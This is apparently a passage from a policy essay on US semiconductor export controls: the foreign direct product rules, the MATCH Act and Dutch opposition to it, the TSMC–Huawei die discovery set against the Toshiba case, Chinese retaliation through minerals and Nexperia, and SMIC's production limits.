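In December 2024 the United States wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule for chip-making equipment. Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell a machine to a Chinese chip factory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), whether it needs an American licence depends on five questions:

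1. Is the machine one of the types of equipment that the rule covers?
2. Does it have a link to American technology? It does if the company made it directly from controlled American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. It also does if it contains a part, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind.
3. Who is the buyer? One version of the rule covers certain advanced machines going anywhere in China. The other covers more types of equipment, but only for companies that carry a special footnote on the Entity List.
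4. Does the seller know, or have reason to know, where the machine is going?
5. Does an exemption apply to the country it is coming from?

The second question excludes almost nothing, because every modern chip-making machine contains chips, and American tools are so common in chip factories that BIS presumes every chip was made with at least one. The chip itself doesn't have to be American, unlike the five-dollar chip that Congressman Bonker complained about in 1987.

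The third question limits the rule much more. The special footnote covered 16 companies at first, although BIS added 140 to the Entity List that day, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

Exemptions matter most for allies. BIS exempted most equipment exported from about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. It reasoned that the exempt governments belonged to the multilateral export control groups and had the authority to control the important equipment themselves. For the most advanced machines, it also offered an exemption to any other country that adopted equivalent controls. The exemptions do not cover Chinese-owned companies exporting from these countries.

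The exemptions avoided a repeat of the 1982 pipeline dispute. But a listed ally keeps its exemption because it could control the equipment, whether or not it does. Members of Congress who want tighter controls object to this.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give those allies a deadline. Its sponsors introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2026. The first version would have named five Chinese companies in the law, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. That version would also have covered immersion DUV sales to any buyer in China.

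The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on 22 April. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give officials 90 days to list the equipment that no Chinese company makes in large volumes to a comparable standard. They would start negotiating with allies at once and report to Congress after 120 days, including on any incentives the allies might need.

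After 240 days, the administration would have to certify that every supplier state had adopted controls with the same practical effect, or name those that had not. Equipment from the named countries would then come under American controls, even if it contained only a trace of controlled American content. The Commerce Department could also restrict American parts. ASML gets the light sources for its machines from a subsidiary in California, so those restrictions would be hard for it to avoid.

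The text leaves much less room for exceptions than the Battle Act did in the 1950s. The administration could extend the deadline only once, by up to 60 days, and only if an ally was already taking steps that American officials could verify. But it could lift the American controls once a country adopted its own, returning authority to that government. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, which would help Samsung and SK Hynix. The act would expire after five years.

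*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate bill set a shorter deadline of 150 days, extendable by up to 90. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill but had not yet published the final text. Eastland reports that, in a late concession, toolmakers could service restricted machines in China with American permission. Earlier provisions would have banned this servicing.

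The Dutch government has campaigned openly against the act. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on making sure it did not pass. A ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to a Politico report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Germany and the European Commission also object.

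The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The company expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025.

European politicians also resent that Washington licenses American firms to sell AI chips to China while asking Europe to withhold chip-making machines. American officials can reply that their own toolmakers already face tighter limits than ASML does, which is true of servicing. But the European complaint is still strong, because an AI chip sold to China helps Chinese AI companies immediately, whereas a lithography machine helps only after a factory has put it to work.

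European governments are also more worried about Russia than about China. The Netherlands has less reason to fear Chinese AI chips than Japan and Norway had to fear Soviet submarines, so Washington has to rely more on pressure.

That pressure may still work. Japan in 1987 and the United Arab Emirates in 2007 both changed their laws when they faced only the threat of a penalty, and the Netherlands has already tightened its controls several times. But Dutch ministers have publicly promised to resist the MATCH Act, so giving way would embarrass them. The United States also couldn't punish ASML very hard without hurting Intel and TSMC's American factories, which need ASML's machines as much as some American electronics firms once needed Toshiba's chips.

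### TSMC and Huawei

The closest modern parallel to the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale involves TSMC. American rules have barred it from making chips for Huawei since 2020, and the company says it has not supplied Huawei since September of that year.

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US Commerce Department. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

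Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two of them, so these dies would be enough for almost 1.5 million processors if none were faulty.

| | Toshiba Machine | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Declared customer | A civilian plant in Leningrad | Sophgo |
| What the company knew | Managers knew they were breaking the rules and lied to their government | TSMC presented itself as unaware of any link to Huawei |
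| How the breach came to light | A letter from a trader involved in the sale | A laboratory took apart a finished product |
| What the company then did | Burned documents and repeated the lie | Reported the matter to Washington |
| Home government's response | Denied the breach for about a year, then tightened its law | Put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025 |
| Penalty | A $15,000 fine in Japan; American sanctions for three years | A possible American fine of $1 billion or more, according to a Reuters report in April 2025 |

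The evidence was much easier to get this time because anyone who obtained an Ascend processor could examine the die, whereas nobody could take apart a milling machine inside a Soviet shipyard. Examining the die proved who had made it without exposing a secret source, though it could not show what TSMC had known.

TSMC could be at fault without intending a breach, because American export rules generally treat a company as knowing what it had reason to know. TSMC worked from its customer's design, so it could see that it was making a large processor suited to AI. It could also have asked why a company like Sophgo needed so many. But TSMC could not tell from the design who would receive the finished chips, and Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders.

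The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025 and changed the rules for every manufacturer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) required manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless BIS trusts the designer. A manufacturer could overcome the presumption if, for example, an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS narrowed those options in November 2026, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. These rules shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which can refuse an order before anything leaves its factory. Toshiba Machine would still have lied under such a rule, but a company in TSMC's position would have had to ask more questions.

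Taiwan's government had good reasons to cooperate. It depends on American protection against China, and TSMC had already reported the problem, so officials had no false story to defend. The US government also had reasons to be careful, since a penalty that disrupted TSMC would disrupt the supply of Nvidia's chips.

### What China can do to supplier states

Under CoCom, a country that refused to sell to the Soviet Union mainly risked losing orders. China can also cut off goods that other countries' factories need. When the United States tightened its controls in December 2024, China banned exports to it of gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials.

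China has even more leverage over rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors, because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets made from them. The requirement applied to every country, and within two months shortages had stopped some production lines at European car-parts makers. In October China adapted the American method of claiming authority over goods made abroad, announcing rules that would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign products containing as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths by value.

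The Nexperia dispute showed how quickly this kind of leverage works. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a Dutch maker of cheap, basic chips. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, saying that Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. The government denied acting under American pressure, but court papers later showed that American officials had told it in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape export restrictions on Wingtech.

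Four days after the Dutch intervention, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 per cent of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers warned of shutdowns within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. China relaxed the ban in November, and the Dutch suspended their order soon afterwards.

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping that autumn, the United States also made a concession, suspending its new rule on the affiliates of listed companies. In return, China suspended the October rare-earth rules and its ban on the three minerals for about a year. If even the United States had to bargain, a smaller supplier state has good reason to fear acting first. A promise to share the losses from Chinese retaliation might persuade the Dutch more than another deadline would.

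### How far Chinese production has come

By late 2026 SMIC was making Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processors without EUV machines. It can print fine patterns with DUV light by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and must line up with the others. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers for the same number of usable chips. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, said Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools.

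SMIC's advanced production still relies on machines from ASML and Nikon. In April 2026, the nearest Chinese equivalent, made by the Shanghai company SMEE, had no confirmed use in production. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, claimed that without foreign tools China "can't make their own chips". But China already has hundreds of these tools. Stopping new sales would limit how far it can expand chip production, while restricting service would gradually reduce its current capacity.

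Tighter controls would probably push China to develop competing chip-making machines faster, as ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues, but China would try to develop them anyway. Chinese suppliers' share of chip-making tool sales in their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and much of that rise happened while ASML was selling China record numbers of machines. BIS also notes that Chinese leaders have sought an independent chip industry for decades.

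A pseudonymous lithography expert told the Hindustan Times that if servicing ended suddenly, Chinese owners would probably hand their machines to a local company, which could hire ASML's former staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. A licence requirement lets Washington avoid that risk by allowing routine repairs while refusing upgrades. ASML would also keep engineers in the factories, where they can see what the machines are making.
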